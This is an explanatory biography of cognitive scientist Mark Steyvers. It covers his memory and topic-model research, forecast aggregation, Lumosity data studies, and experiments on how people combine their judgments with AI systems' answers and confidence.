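# Mark Steyvers: his career in cognitive science and his research on how people work with AI

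## Who is Mark Steyvers, and how did his career run?

Mark Steyvers is a professor of cognitive sciences at the University of California, Irvine (UCI). Cognitive science studies how minds take in, store and use information. Steyvers describes mental processes with equations and checks the equations against what people do. He first studied memory for words. He then helped establish topic models, a statistical method for finding the subjects in a large body of text, as a standard tool. In recent years he has studied artificial intelligence and the people who use it.

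Researchers who study human trust in AI cite him mainly for that recent work. With the computer scientist Padhraic Smyth, he has studied when a person and a machine do better together than either does alone. He has also measured how much people's confidence in a large language model's answers differs from the model's own confidence in them. A large language model is an AI system trained on text to predict the next word or word fragment. Given "The opposite of hot is", it assigns most of the probability to "cold". It writes whole answers by repeating that step.

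### From Indiana to Irvine

Steyvers received his doctorate from Indiana University in 2000. His adviser was Richard Shiffrin, according to *Mark Steyvers* on Neurotree, a database of who trained whom in academia. Shiffrin is a memory theorist best known for a 1968 model, built with Richard Atkinson, that separates short-term from long-term memory. In his dissertation, *Modeling semantic and orthographic similarity effects on memory for individual words* (2000), Steyvers modelled how similarities in meaning and in spelling affect people's memory for single words.

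Steyvers was building cognitive models, which are mathematical descriptions of mental processes and are judged by whether they predict behaviour. In a textbook example, people study a list of words, then see a mixture of old and new words and say "old" or "new" to each. The model assumes that every test word produces some feeling of familiarity, that this feeling varies from word to word along a bell curve, and that studied words average one standard deviation higher than new ones. A person says "old" whenever familiarity passes a cut-off. If the cut-off is halfway between the two averages, the model predicts that people will say "old" to 69% of the old words and, wrongly, to 31% of the new ones. If people are then paid for every old word they catch, they should lower the cut-off. If it drops to the average of the new words, the figures become 84% and 50%. The model predicts that both figures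 will rise together, so an experiment can prove it wrong.

He went from Indiana to Stanford University as a postdoctoral fellow and worked there with Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths, who were applying Bayesian inference to the mind. Bayesian inference uses the rules of probability to update how likely a hypothesis is in light of evidence. Suppose a reader sees the word "bat" and thinks the text is equally likely to be about animals or sport. The next noun is "cave", which appears in 6% of passages about animals and 1% of passages about sport. The odds are now six to one in favor of animals, so the reader should be about 86% sure the text is about them. Steyvers has used Bayesian inference both as a theory of how people think and as a statistical method for fitting models to data.

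By 2004 Steyvers was an assistant professor at Irvine, according to an Iowa State University announcement that he and Iowa State's Kenneth Malmberg had won a Young Investigator Award from the American Psychological Association. The prize was for researchers less than three years past the doctorate. The winning article was about recognition memory, specifically why people more easily recognise words that occur in few kinds of context. In 2005 he won the Society of Experimental Psychologists' *Early Investigator Award*, then in its third year. Tenenbaum won it in 2007 and Griffiths in 2010.

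### Posts and offices

CNLM's *Mark Steyvers, Ph.D*, a profile from Irvine's centre for research on learning and memory, lists joint appointments in computer science and in psychology and social behavior. The computer science post fits his publication record, which has long spanned both fields, and his outside work. He has advised companies including eBay, Yahoo, Netflix and the dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster on machine learning problems, according to GESDA's *Mark Steyvers*, a biography from a Geneva science-diplomacy foundation. The main American science and health funders have supported his research, as have military and intelligence research agencies.

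Steyvers was president of the Society for Mathematical Psychology from 2012 to 2014. *Syracuse University Psychologist Elected President of the Society for Mathematical Psychology* (Scalese, 2014) put its membership at 250 when Amy Criss succeeded him. The field is concentrated in a few universities. Of the 29 presidents the society lists since 1990, five are affiliated with Indiana, where Steyvers trained, and five with Irvine, where he made his career. GESDA lists him as associate editor of *Computational Brain & Behavior* and consulting editor of *Psychological Review*, and as a former associate editor of *Psychonomic Bulletin & Review* and the *Journal of Mathematical Psychology*.

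Steyvers is a professor in the UCI Department of Cognitive Sciences, but it is unclear whether he currently chairs it. In November 2026 the department's directory listed both him and Gregory Hickok as chair, while an older contact page lists only Steyvers. Hickok had the title in the directory by August 2026, but in November 2025 the UC Irvine News page *cognitive sciences* still described him as chair of a different department, Language Science. Hickok most likely took over during 2026 and nobody corrected Steyvers's entry, though this is an inference from the dates.

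### Pooling many people's judgments

In the middle of his career, Steyvers studied how to combine many people's opinions into one that is better than most of them, a problem that seems unrelated to memory. The department's brochure, *Cognitive Sciences Graduate Program 2018* (2018), lists "collective intelligence" among his interests. This work depends on three ideas that recur throughout his research on AI.

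Confidence here means a probability that an answer is right or that an event will happen, as in "Canberra, and I'm 90% sure." Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 days, it should rain on about 70 of them, and if it rains on only 50, the forecaster is overconfident. Discrimination, which psychologists also call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% of the time if the person were guessing.

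Forecasts can have good calibration without discrimination, and vice versa. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning has perfect calibration but no discrimination. Another who says "60%" before every wet day and "50%" before every dry one has terrible calibration but perfect discrimination, so anyone who noticed the pattern would know when it was going to rain. Poor calibration can often be repaired afterwards with a simple formula that relabels the numbers, but relabelling a constant "30%" can't separate wet days from dry ones.

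*Forecast aggregation via recalibration* (2014), which Steyvers wrote with Brandon Turner and three other colleagues, applied that kind of repair. A plain average of many people's forecasts usually beats the typical individual, but averaging does not remove biases that everyone shares. The team therefore corrected the forecasts using a formula with two adjustable numbers, a and b. If p is the stated probability and q the corrected one, then log(q/(1−q)) = a·log(p/(1−p)) + b. Changing a moves forecasts away from 50% or towards it. With a = 2 and b = 0, for example, a forecast of 70% becomes 84%. Changing b moves all forecasts up or down. If events that people rate at 70% happen only half the time, then with a = 1, a b of about −0.85 lowers the 70% to 50%. The team estimated a and b from forecasts on questions whose outcomes were already known.

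One can correct each person's forecast and then average, or average first and correct the result. One can also average either the probabilities themselves or their log-odds, the quantity log(p/(1−p)) in the formula. This choice matters when somebody is nearly certain. Forecasts of 60% and 99% average to just under 80% as probabilities but to about 92% as log-odds. Turner, Steyvers and their colleagues compared the combinations on real forecasts of world events. They used the Brier score, the squared distance between a forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. Among the simpler versions, correcting each person first and then averaging in log-odds did best. It cut the error of the plain average by more than a quarter and beat it on over four in five of the questions. A more elaborate version, which allowed each forecaster a personal bias, did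 about equally well, so most of the gain came from correcting a bias that people shared. That makes the method easier to use, because estimating one person's bias takes many forecasts from that person. But it still requires a stock of settled questions similar to the new ones.

Steyvers took the same approach to memory. In *The Wisdom of Crowds in the Recollection of Order Information* (2009), he, Michael Lee and two colleagues asked people to put historical events and other sets of items in order from memory. They treated each person's list as a scrambled copy of one true order and used Bayesian inference to estimate that order. The estimates tended to be at least as close to the truth as the best individuals' lists, even though the method did not use the correct answers. In 2015 he published a chapter on collective performance in recognition memory in a volume in honour of Shiffrin.

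### Learning from millions of games

For his other mid-career project, Steyvers worked outside the laboratory, analysing records of play that Lumos Labs shared from Lumosity, its commercial website of brain-training games. His main subject was task switching, the ability to change quickly from one rule to another. In the game he used, leaves drift across the screen, and their colour determines whether the player should report the direction they point or the direction they move. People slow down just after the rule changes, and the size of that delay is a measure of mental flexibility. In *A large-scale analysis of task switching practice effects across the lifespan* (2019), Steyvers and three colleagues fitted a cognitive model that tracks how fast information about the current rule becomes available as a person decides. Practice helped every age group, and older adults most. After extensive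 practice, some older people performed much like younger people who had practised less, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *University of California Irvine* (2020).

These players chose for themselves when to stop, which can make the data misleading. If weak players quit, the average performance of those who remain will rise even when nobody learns anything. In a separate 2019 paper on 54 million plays, Steyvers and Aaron Benjamin found that the problem depends on age. Older adults who performed poorly were more likely to quit than older adults who performed well, while younger adults showed no such pattern. An uncorrected learning curve would therefore overstate how much older adults improve. Steyvers and Benjamin corrected for this by modeling the decision to keep playing together with the learning itself.

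In another study, with Robert Schafer of Lumos Labs, Steyvers followed 36,297 people through 51 games and showed that a person's progress on some games predicts the whole course of their learning on a game whose data the analysis had not yet used. Steyvers's results concern skill at the games and don't show that playing them improves thinking in daily life. Lumos Labs had advertised such benefits, and in 2016 it paid $2 million to settle US Federal Trade Commission charges that the advertising was deceptive.

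In 2020 the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data protection, gave Steyvers and Lumos Labs its first Award for Research Data Stewardship for the way they handled the data in their collaboration. Steyvers had asked only for response times, accuracy and age. He signed a licence that barred him from reselling the data or trying to identify the players, and the company removed names, addresses and other identifiers before he saw anything. The Forum says the data came from one game, but the UCI School of Social Sciences (2020) says two. In the university's announcement, Steyvers said the arrangement gave him access to "the right data, without fear of compromising individual privacy".

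### Turning to machines

By then he had already begun asking the same questions about machines that he had been asking about people. Neurotree records a grant that he and Smyth held from 2019 to 2023 to study how much confidence to place in the predictions of machine learning systems, which, like forecasters, can be overconfident. He then turned to language models. *Mark Steyvers*, a bibliography of his computer science papers, has at least 80 entries from 2002 to 2025. Those for 2025 are largely about human-AI collaboration and metacognition, the ability to judge one's own knowledge and performance.

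When a person uses an AI system, there are two kinds of confidence to measure, the model's and the person's. Suppose a language model faces a question with four possible answers and internally gives the second a probability of 60%, which is the model confidence. The model then writes a fluent paragraph explaining why the second answer is correct, and a person who reads it judges the answer 90% likely to be right, which is the human confidence. Each has its own calibration and discrimination, and the person sees only the paragraph, not the model's probability.

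## What did his early models of memory and meaning do?

Steyvers's work on confidence began with memory. A person who says "that word was on the list" is judging from incomplete evidence. In 1997 Steyvers and his adviser, Shiffrin, published a model of how well someone could make that judgment. He and Griffiths then developed a way to learn the meanings of words from text, which other researchers adopted for sorting documents.

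### Recognising a word from a faulty record

The textbook model of recognition doesn't explain where the feeling of familiarity comes from. Shiffrin and Steyvers (1997), in *A model for recognition memory*, derived it from the contents of memory. Their model, REM (for "retrieving effectively from memory"), treats a word as a list of features, each a whole number that stands for some unspecified property. Higher numbers are rarer. The value v occurs with probability g(1−g)^(v−1), so if g is 0.4, 40% of features have the value 1, 24% have the value 2 and about 14% the value 3.

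In Shiffrin and Steyvers's model, studying a word leaves a memory trace that omits some of the word's features and gets others wrong. Each stored feature is copied correctly with probability c, which they set at 0.7, and otherwise takes a random value.

When a test word appears, the model compares it with every trace from the list. Each comparison gives a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that pattern of matches and mismatches if the trace came from the test word, divided by its probability if the trace came from some other word. Every mismatch multiplies the ratio by 1−c, or 0.3, because a trace of the same word can mismatch only through a copying error. Every match on a value with probability p multiplies it by (c + (1−c)p)/p, which is 2.05 for the value 1, 5.16 for a 3 and about 23 for a 6. Sharing a rare feature is much better evidence than sharing a common one, just as two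 witnesses who both mention a purple car are more likely to have seen the same car than two who both mention a grey one.

The average of the ratios gives the odds that the word was on the list, assuming that half the test words were. If the average is above 1, the person answers "old". In Shiffrin and Steyvers's example, someone studies two words with the features 6-1-1-3 and 3-2-1-1. The traces are 0-1-0-3 and 2-2-1-0, where 0 means nothing was stored and the first 2 in the second trace is an error. When the first word appears at test, it matches its own trace on a 1 and a 3, for a ratio of 2.05 × 5.16 = 10.58. Against the other trace it has two mismatches and one match, for a ratio of 0.18. The average is 5.38, so the answer is "old", with about 84% confidence. A new word, 2-3-4-3, fits the first trace fairly well (a ratio of 1.55) and the second badly (0.29). The average is 0.92, so the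 answer is "new".

This arithmetic can explain why people recognise rare words better than common ones. They say "old" more often to rare words they have studied and less often to rare words they haven't. Shiffrin and Steyvers assumed that rare words have rarer features. In their simulations, values of 3 or more made up 46% of a rare word's features and 30% of a common word's. When a studied rare word is compared with its own trace, the matches are therefore stronger evidence that it was studied. When a new rare word is compared with the traces of other words, fewer features match by accident. REM produces this pattern with the cut-off fixed at 1, whereas most earlier models had to assume that people notice how rare each test word is and adjust their cut-off to suit.

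REM also explains why studying some words on a list for longer doesn't make the others harder to recognise. Longer study leaves a fuller memory trace, which has more features that can mismatch a different word. Adding words to the list does make recognition harder, because each extra trace is another chance of an accidental match.

Shiffrin and Steyvers picked parameter values that gave roughly realistic accuracy, without fitting the model closely to any one experiment, and showed that its predictions went in the right directions. They assumed that rare words have rare features, and they presented the result as a sign that the explanation was plausible, not as evidence against rival ones. They also checked whether the model worked only because its memory held nothing but the list. When they added 20,000 older traces and used the context of the experiment to filter them, about five got through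 on an average test, and the predictions hardly changed.

James McClelland and Mark Chappell had independently developed a model similar to REM. Later work has found gaps in REM. In *Modeling list-strength and spacing effects*, Ensor, Surprenant and Neath (2019) pointed out that its original version treated back-to-back and spaced-out repetitions alike, although people generally remember more when repetitions are spaced out. Criss and Howard (2015) centred their review of recognition models on REM but found it unsatisfactory that no single model covered both recognition and recall.

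### Giving the features content

REM's features are random numbers, so the model can predict how rare words in general will do but not which particular words a person will confuse. *Integrating word-form representations with global similarity computation in recognition memory* (Osth and Zhang, 2023) describes how Steyvers replaced the random numbers with information about real words in his dissertation. For meaning, he used records of free association, in which people see a word and give the first word that comes to mind. For spelling, he coded each letter by its position, so that "cat" became c in first place, a in second and t in third. Someone who had studied "mate" and "late" should then be more likely to say they had also studied "date", because it shares three letters in the same places with each.

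Coding letters by position can miss similarities in spelling. "Nation" and "station" look alike, but counting from the left, they have no letter in the same place. Osth and Zhang compared several spelling codes on four sets of recognition data, and codes based on the relative order of letters did better in three of them. They also found that spelling contributed almost as much as meaning to false recognition, which supports Steyvers's decision to model both.

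### Finding the topics in a pile of documents

Collecting meanings through free association is slow because researchers have to test many people on every word, while a topic model needs only text. The model treats each topic as a probability distribution over words and each document as a mixture of topics. David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan introduced the version that Steyvers used, latent Dirichlet allocation, in 2003. In *Finding scientific topics* (2004), Griffiths and Steyvers presented a simple algorithm for fitting it and tried it on a decade of scientific papers.

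The model assumes that each document has a mixture of topics, say 70% money and 30% rivers. Each word is produced by picking a topic at random in those proportions and then picking a word at random from that topic. If "loan" makes up a third of the money topic and none of the river topic, each word in this document has a 0.7 × 1/3, or about 23%, chance of being "loan". People don't write this way, but the assumption lets a computer work backwards from the words to the topics that probably produced them.

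Working backwards means deciding which topic each word came from, and with T topics and n words there are T^n possible answers, far too many to list. Griffiths and Steyvers used Gibbs sampling, a technique that statisticians and physicists had developed for problems of this size. It starts by giving every word in the collection a random topic. It then goes through the words one at a time, sets aside the word's current topic and draws a new one according to this rule:

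P(topic j) ∝ (A + β)/(B + Wβ) × (C + α)/(D + Tα)

- A is how many other occurrences of the same word, anywhere in the collection, currently belong to topic j.
- B is how many other words of any kind currently belong to topic j.
- C is how many other words in the same document currently belong to topic j.
- D is how many other words the document has.
- W is the number of different words in the vocabulary, and T is the number of topics.
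- α and β are small constants that keep any probability from being exactly zero.

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so one calculates the right-hand side for every topic and divides each result by the total. The fraction with β measures how typical the word is of the topic, and the fraction with α measures how prominent the topic is in the document.

*Probabilistic Topic Models*, a chapter by Steyvers and Griffiths, includes three tiny documents that one can try the rule on. A money document contains "money" three times, "bank" three times and "loan" twice. A river document contains "river" three times, "bank" three times and "stream" twice. A mixed document contains "money" twice, "bank" three times, and "loan", "river" and "stream" once each. Suppose the sampler has assigned every word in the money document to the money topic and every word in the river document to the river topic. In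 the mixed document, it has assigned "river", "stream" and one "bank" to the river topic and the other five words to the money topic.

Reassigning that one "bank" starts with removing it from the counts. The money topic then has 13 words in total, including five of the other eight occurrences of "bank", and the river topic has 10, including the remaining three. Of the other seven words in the mixed document, five belong to the money topic and two to the river topic. The vocabulary has five distinct words, and setting α and β to 1 keeps the arithmetic simple. The table also shows the result for a "bank" in the river document, with the first "bank" returned to its original topic.

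| Where "bank" occurs | Topic | Fit of word to topic | Fit of topic to document | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed document | Money | 6/18 | 6/9 | 0.222 | 71% |
| Mixed document | River | 4/15 | 3/9 | 0.089 | 29% |
| River document | Money | 6/18 | 1/9 | 0.037 | 14% |
| River document | River | 4/15 | 8/9 | 0.237 | 86% |

The word fits each topic equally well in both cases, but the other words in the document differ, and that is enough to reverse the answer. Because the sampler draws topics at random instead of always taking the likelier one, it can recover from a bad early guess. Steyvers and Griffiths also generated 16 documents from two known topics, each with three words that had a probability of one third. After 64 passes, the estimates of those probabilities ranged from 0.25 to 0.40, which is reasonable for so little text.

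### Ten years of science

Griffiths and Steyvers ran the algorithm on all 28,154 abstracts that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published from 1991 to 2001. After they dropped very rare words and words like "the", about three million words remained. They tried between 50 and 1,000 topics and found that 300 accounted for the text best. A smaller β produces more and narrower topics, so the best number depends partly on β, which the researchers choose, and is not a count of the subjects in science.

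Researchers who publish in PNAS assign each paper to one of 33 categories, such as ecology or pharmacology. The algorithm never used those labels, yet nearly every category had a characteristic topic. A topic full of words about climate change, for example, was characteristic of ecology, geology and geophysics. The exception was economics, which had only three abstracts in the year studied. Some topics were collections of words that scientists use to describe data or hedge their claims, rather than subjects, so somebody still has to read the word lists before drawing conclusions from them.

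Griffiths and Steyvers then followed the topics over time. Interest rose steadily in 54 of them and fell steadily in 50. Interest grew fastest in climate change, gene knockout (switching off a gene to see what it does) and programmed cell death. It fell most in sequencing and cloning, structural biology, and immunology. These trends come from one journal and may differ from those in science as a whole.

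With Smyth, Steyvers extended the method to the people who write documents. In the author-topic model, each author has a mixture of topics, and a paper by several authors draws on all of their mixtures. If a statistician writes one paper with a neuroscientist and another with an economist, the model can infer what the statistician contributes from the words the papers share. The group first proposed the model in 2004, and Rosen-Zvi, Chemudugunta and colleagues (2010) described it in a journal article, *Learning author-topic models from text corpora*.

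### Topics as a theory of word meaning

Griffiths and Steyvers also treated topics as a hypothesis about the mind. In *Prediction and Semantic Association* (2002), they argued that one word brings another to mind because people are predicting which concepts will come up next. Griffiths, Steyvers and Tenenbaum developed this into a theory in *Topics in Semantic Representation* (2007). A person who reads "bank" is unsure whether the topic is finance or the countryside. Reading "stream" next removes the doubt and makes words like "meadow" more likely. Since the probabilities of all the topics must add up to 1, making one topic more likely makes others less likely. In their model, "nurse" raises the probability of "doctor" about twentyfold, while "hockey" cuts it to a quarter. This fits experiments in which an irrelevant word slows people's recognition of the next one.

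The topic model's main rival was latent semantic analysis (LSA), which represents each word as a point in a space and measures how closely two words are related by the angle between them. Griffiths and colleagues trained both models on the same 37,651 passages from school and college reading and tested them on people's free associations to 4,471 words. The topic model's top prediction matched the most common response for 16% of the words, compared with 12% for LSA and 10% for a simple count of which words appear in the same documents.

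Their more interesting argument was that a space can't represent some of the ways people associate words. The angle between "keg" and "beer" is the same in both directions, but people who see "keg" often say "beer" and rarely the reverse. In a space, two words that are both very close to a third must also be fairly close to each other. Yet "asteroid" goes with "belt" and "belt" goes with "buckle", while "asteroid" and "buckle" are unrelated. Topics allow both patterns because a word can belong to several topics and share only one of them with each neighbour. The evidence from pairs like "keg" and "beer" is weaker than it looks, though, because the topic model got the direction right for 80% of them, but so did the simple rule that people tend to answer with the more common word.

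Griffiths and colleagues also tested the models against a finding from Steyvers's earlier work with Tenenbaum. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Semantic Networks* (2005), Steyvers and Tenenbaum built networks of related words from free associations, *Roget's Thesaurus* and WordNet, a database of word meanings. In all three, most words had few links and a handful of hubs had very many, yet almost any word could be reached from any other in a few steps. They proposed that networks develop this shape because a new word usually refines the meaning of a word that already has many links, and takes on some of those links. Other kinds of growth can also produce hubs, so we can't tell how a network grew from its final shape alone. Hubs are a problem for LSA because it represents words as points in a space, where it is hard for one point to be a close neighbour of hundreds of others. When Griffiths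 and colleagues built networks from each model's predictions, the topic model came much closer than LSA to the human pattern of hubs.

### Word order, and what came next

Topic models are often criticized for ignoring word order. A topic model treats "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same document, though their meanings differ. Steyvers and Griffiths accepted that word order carries information their model didn't use, and replied that the model could be extended. With Blei and Tenenbaum, they built a version that learns some grammar along with the topics, and Andrews and Vigliocco (2010) added word sequences to the 2007 theory. Their reply works well for identifying what a document is about, which seldom depends on word order, but the original model leaves out too much to explain how people understand sentences.

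Neural networks have since replaced topic models for much everyday text analysis. They turn a word or passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Researchers can group documents by their embeddings or have a large language model label them. Memory researchers have made the same change. Osth and Zhang, for example, took their word meanings from word2vec, an embedding method from 2013. Word2vec gives "bank" the same list of numbers in every sentence, so it has the problem with ambiguous words that Griffiths and colleagues saw in LSA. Current language models avoid this problem by computing a new list each time a word occurs, based on the surrounding words and their order.

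Researchers still use topic models to survey research literatures. *The blessing and curse of "no strings attached"*, a review of studies on psychological health and working life, used latent Dirichlet allocation to sort its papers. Topic models have an advantage over embeddings for this task because each topic is a list of words that anyone can check, while the individual numbers in an embedding mean nothing to a reader.

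## When do a person and an AI do better together than either alone?

Steyvers and Smyth have met over coffee to talk about their projects since the early 2000s, according to UC Irvine's *Culture of collaboration leads to cutting edge work in AI* (2022). In 2019 the National Science Foundation funded two of their proposals on people and AI, and they brought in doctoral students from both departments. In *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021), Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers developed algorithms that merge a person's single answer with the probabilities a model gives to all the possible answers. The task was much like pooling people's forecasts, which Steyvers had worked on earlier, except that one of the forecasters was a machine.

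### Two opinions on one picture

Suppose a blurry photograph is equally likely to show a cat or a dog. A person is 70% sure it's a cat, and a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, gives a 60% probability that it's a cat. If both are well calibrated and their errors are independent, the way to combine their estimates is to multiply the odds. The person's odds are 7 to 3 and the classifier's are 3 to 2, so the combined odds are 3.5 to 1, or about 78%. A plain average would give 65%, which is less than the person's own confidence even though the classifier also rated a cat more likely.

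If the classifier is instead 60% sure it's a dog, the odds of a cat fall to 14 to 9, a probability of 61%, so the combined answer is still "cat". If the classifier is 80% sure it's a dog, the combined answer switches to "dog", at 63%. When the person and the classifier disagree, the combined answer matches that of whichever is more confident.

A second opinion adds less information when it shares the first one's errors. If the person and the classifier both relied on the same pointed ear, their agreement is hardly more informative than one opinion, and the probability of a cat should stay near 70%. Someone who multiplied the odds anyway would be overconfident. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, a working paper from Northwestern University's business school, calls this mistake correlation neglect.

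### The 2022 model

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested these ideas on 1,200 photographs in 16 categories, such as cats, ovens and aeroplanes. They distorted each photograph at four levels of noise, which made 4,800 images. Each of 145 people classified 200 images and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five neural networks classified all the images. The team trained each network on noisy images for different lengths of time, so that some versions were worse than people and others were better.

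A network gives a probability for each of the 16 labels, while a person gives one label and a rough confidence rating. Neither sees the other's answers. To make the two comparable, the model assumes that both have a hidden score for every label, and that the correct label tends to score higher. These scores determine the network's 16 probabilities and the person's chosen label and stated confidence. From images with known answers, the model estimates how reliable the person and the network each are, how informative a rating of "high" is, and how strongly their scores correlate. It then calculates the most probable label for new images.

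A second opinion of almost any kind helps, so Steyvers and colleagues set a harder test than beating one person or one network. The mixed pair had to beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks. Whether it does depends on how good each partner is and how correlated their scores are. Let h be the gap between the person's average score for the correct label and for a wrong one, measured in standard deviations. Let m be the same gap for the network, and ρ the correlation between their scores. If both sets of scores are equally spread out, the gap for the pair is

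r = √[(h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²)]

and the pair with the largest r is the most accurate. Take two partners who are each right 70% of the time on a question with two possible answers. If their scores are uncorrelated, they will be right 77% of the time together. With a correlation of 0.33, which the team used for a person and a network, they will be right 74% of the time. With 0.62, the figure for two people, it's only 72%.

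Under the formula, the partners' abilities also have to be close for a mixed pair to do best. If the person is right 70% of the time, the network has to be right between about 66% and 77% of the time. Below that range two people would do better, and above it two networks would. If the person's and the network's scores were uncorrelated, the range would widen to 60% to 90%.

The experiment confirmed this. The correlation was around 0.4 between a person and a network, compared with about 0.7 between two people or two networks. On some images, at most one person in six was right but at least four of the five networks were. On others, the networks were wrong and everyone was right. Across 320 comparisons, a person paired with a network did best only when the two were fairly close in accuracy. AlexNet, one of the weaker networks, didn't always add more than a second person would have.

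Confidence mattered most on the noisiest images. With labels alone, the mixed pairs were right 64% of the time. This rose to 69% with people's confidence ratings added, 71% with the networks' probabilities added instead, and 72% with both. Correcting for the labels that each partner tended to mix up brought it to 75%. Asking people how sure they are is therefore an easy way to improve accuracy.

The method needs a set of cases with known answers and treats all participants as interchangeable. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the theoretical analysis also assumes the model's parameters are known, whereas in practice one has to estimate them. Still, the main idea has held up in medical diagnosis. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100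 realistic written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI systems did best because the two made different errors.

### When the person has the last word

In most real settings, a person such as a doctor reads the AI's suggestion and decides, without a formula to combine their answers. In *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Steyvers and Kumar (2024) set out what has to go right for this to work.

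The first challenge is to understand when complementarity is possible. A team may fail because the AI is far better than the person and makes many of the same mistakes, so that no way of combining their answers would beat the AI alone. It may also fail because the person follows the AI at the wrong times. Steyvers and Kumar suggest distinguishing these cases by statistically combining the person's and the AI's independent answers. If the combined answers are better than either's alone but the person's final decisions aren't, the person is using the advice badly.

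The second challenge is people's mental models of the AI, meaning their beliefs about what it can do. A well-known 2015 experiment found that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms humans. Steyvers and Kumar object that its participants chose only once whether to rely on the algorithm and never learned how that choice turned out. People who make this choice many times and see the results tend to become more selective about when to rely on the algorithm.

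The third challenge is designing the interaction, including when advice should appear and how much information should come with it. A driver-assistance system, for instance, has to show its confidence level without distracting the driver.

Reliance on AI is hard to study because a person can agree with the AI without relying on it. If the AI answers "bear" and the person then does too, the person may have followed the AI or may have recognized the bear independently. Researchers often ask for the person's answer before showing the AI's advice, but many real systems show the advice immediately. In *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) built a cognitive model that infers reliance without that first answer.

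Their model uses trials without AI to estimate each person's skill and each image's difficulty, then uses these to estimate θ, the chance that the person would have been right unaided. The chance that the person switches to the AI's answer when the two differ is α. If the AI is right, the person's final answer is right with probability θ + (1 − θ)α. For example, if someone would get certain images right half the time alone and 80% of the time with correct advice, α is 0.6. The model estimates α separately for each combination of the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and the AI's overall accuracy.

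Tejeda and colleagues tried this on 60 people who saw the AI's advice together with each noisy image. Another 75 people answered first and saw the advice afterwards, so the team could count how often they switched answers. The strategies inferred for the first group closely resembled those observed in the second. People followed the AI more when they were unsure, when it was confident, and when it was more accurate overall.

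The participants' strategies were also good. With the least accurate of three classifiers, the average strategy did better than 97% of randomly generated ones, and with the other two it did better than 87% and 92%. Random strategies are fairly easy to beat, since many are foolish, such as following the AI mainly when it's unsure. Stronger evidence is that the least accurate classifier was worse than people on average and still improved their answers. With the two more accurate classifiers, however, people did only about as well as the AI alone.

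### When a less accurate AI helps more

When people use an AI's confidence to decide when to follow it, a less accurate AI could be more useful than a more accurate one if its confidence better distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) works out when this happens. In their theory, a well-calibrated person follows the AI whenever its answer is more likely to be right than their own.

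Suppose a person and an AI are each right 55% of the time, and the AI is always confident when right and unsure when wrong. The person follows the AI when it's confident and answers the other 45% of questions alone. If the person does as well on those as on any others, they get 55% of them right, for a total of about 80%. A second AI is right 66% of the time, but it's no more confident when right than when wrong. The best the person can do is always follow it and get 66%. The first AI's advantage disappears if the person knows almost nothing, because they then get few of the remaining questions right.

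Li and Steyvers tested this with 110 people, who watched coloured dots scroll down a screen for three seconds and said which of four colours was most common. They gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their answer. Each person worked with one of five simulated AIs for 100 trials and learned the right answer after each one. In the table, a discrimination of 50% means the AI's confidence was uninformative.

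| AI's accuracy | AI's discrimination | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 76% | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 89% | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 99% | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 99% | 57% | 78% |

The AI with 55% accuracy helped people more than three AIs with 66% accuracy did. It tied with the more accurate AI that had the same discrimination, although the theory predicts that the more accurate one should help more. But each group had only 21 to 23 people, and the players in the last group were slightly better, so the tie doesn't mean much.

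Li and Steyvers set accuracy and discrimination independently, but in real systems they tend to rise together. Across 102 variants of open language models on a reading test, the correlation between the two was 0.84, so a more accurate model will usually have better discrimination too.

### From accuracy to experience

An AI can only help people who are willing to use it. In 2025 Steyvers's group began to measure both how well people did with an AI and whether they liked working with it. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025), Steyvers's group and the Honda Research Institute had people play a game alongside an AI agent. The person and the agent both chased moving targets worth different numbers of points, and the goal was a high team score. The researchers analysed data from 287 people, each of whom tried two of five agents and said which they preferred.

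The "Ignorant" agent planned the best route for itself and ignored the human. "Omit" planned the same way but skipped any target the human was already chasing. The other three were variations on Omit. "Divide" kept to the half of the field away from the human, "Bottom-Feeder" went for the low-value targets, and "Delay" waited before starting a plan.

Players chose Ignorant in only 20% of comparisons when there were few targets and 23% when there were many, compared with 65% and 62% for Omit. Being considerate lowered the team's score only slightly. Ignorant's teams scored best when targets were scarce, with Omit's close behind, and there was no significant difference between the two when targets were plentiful. Players' choices depended on the gap between their score and the agent's, not on how many points either scored. They preferred agents that scored about as much as they did, and minded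 falling behind more than being ahead. A much more capable AI could be unpopular for that reason alone, though a 25-minute game can't show whether people would feel the same about an AI that did part of their job.

Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, asked when an AI should withhold advice. They give the example of a driver who learns to ignore collision warnings after getting one every time they pull into their garage. In their model, engagement is the probability that the user follows the AI's advice. Each piece of advice the user didn't need multiplies engagement by 0.7, so five in a row reduce it from 100% to 17%. When advice prevents a mistake, or the user ignores it and makes the mistake, engagement closes 30% of the gap to 100%.

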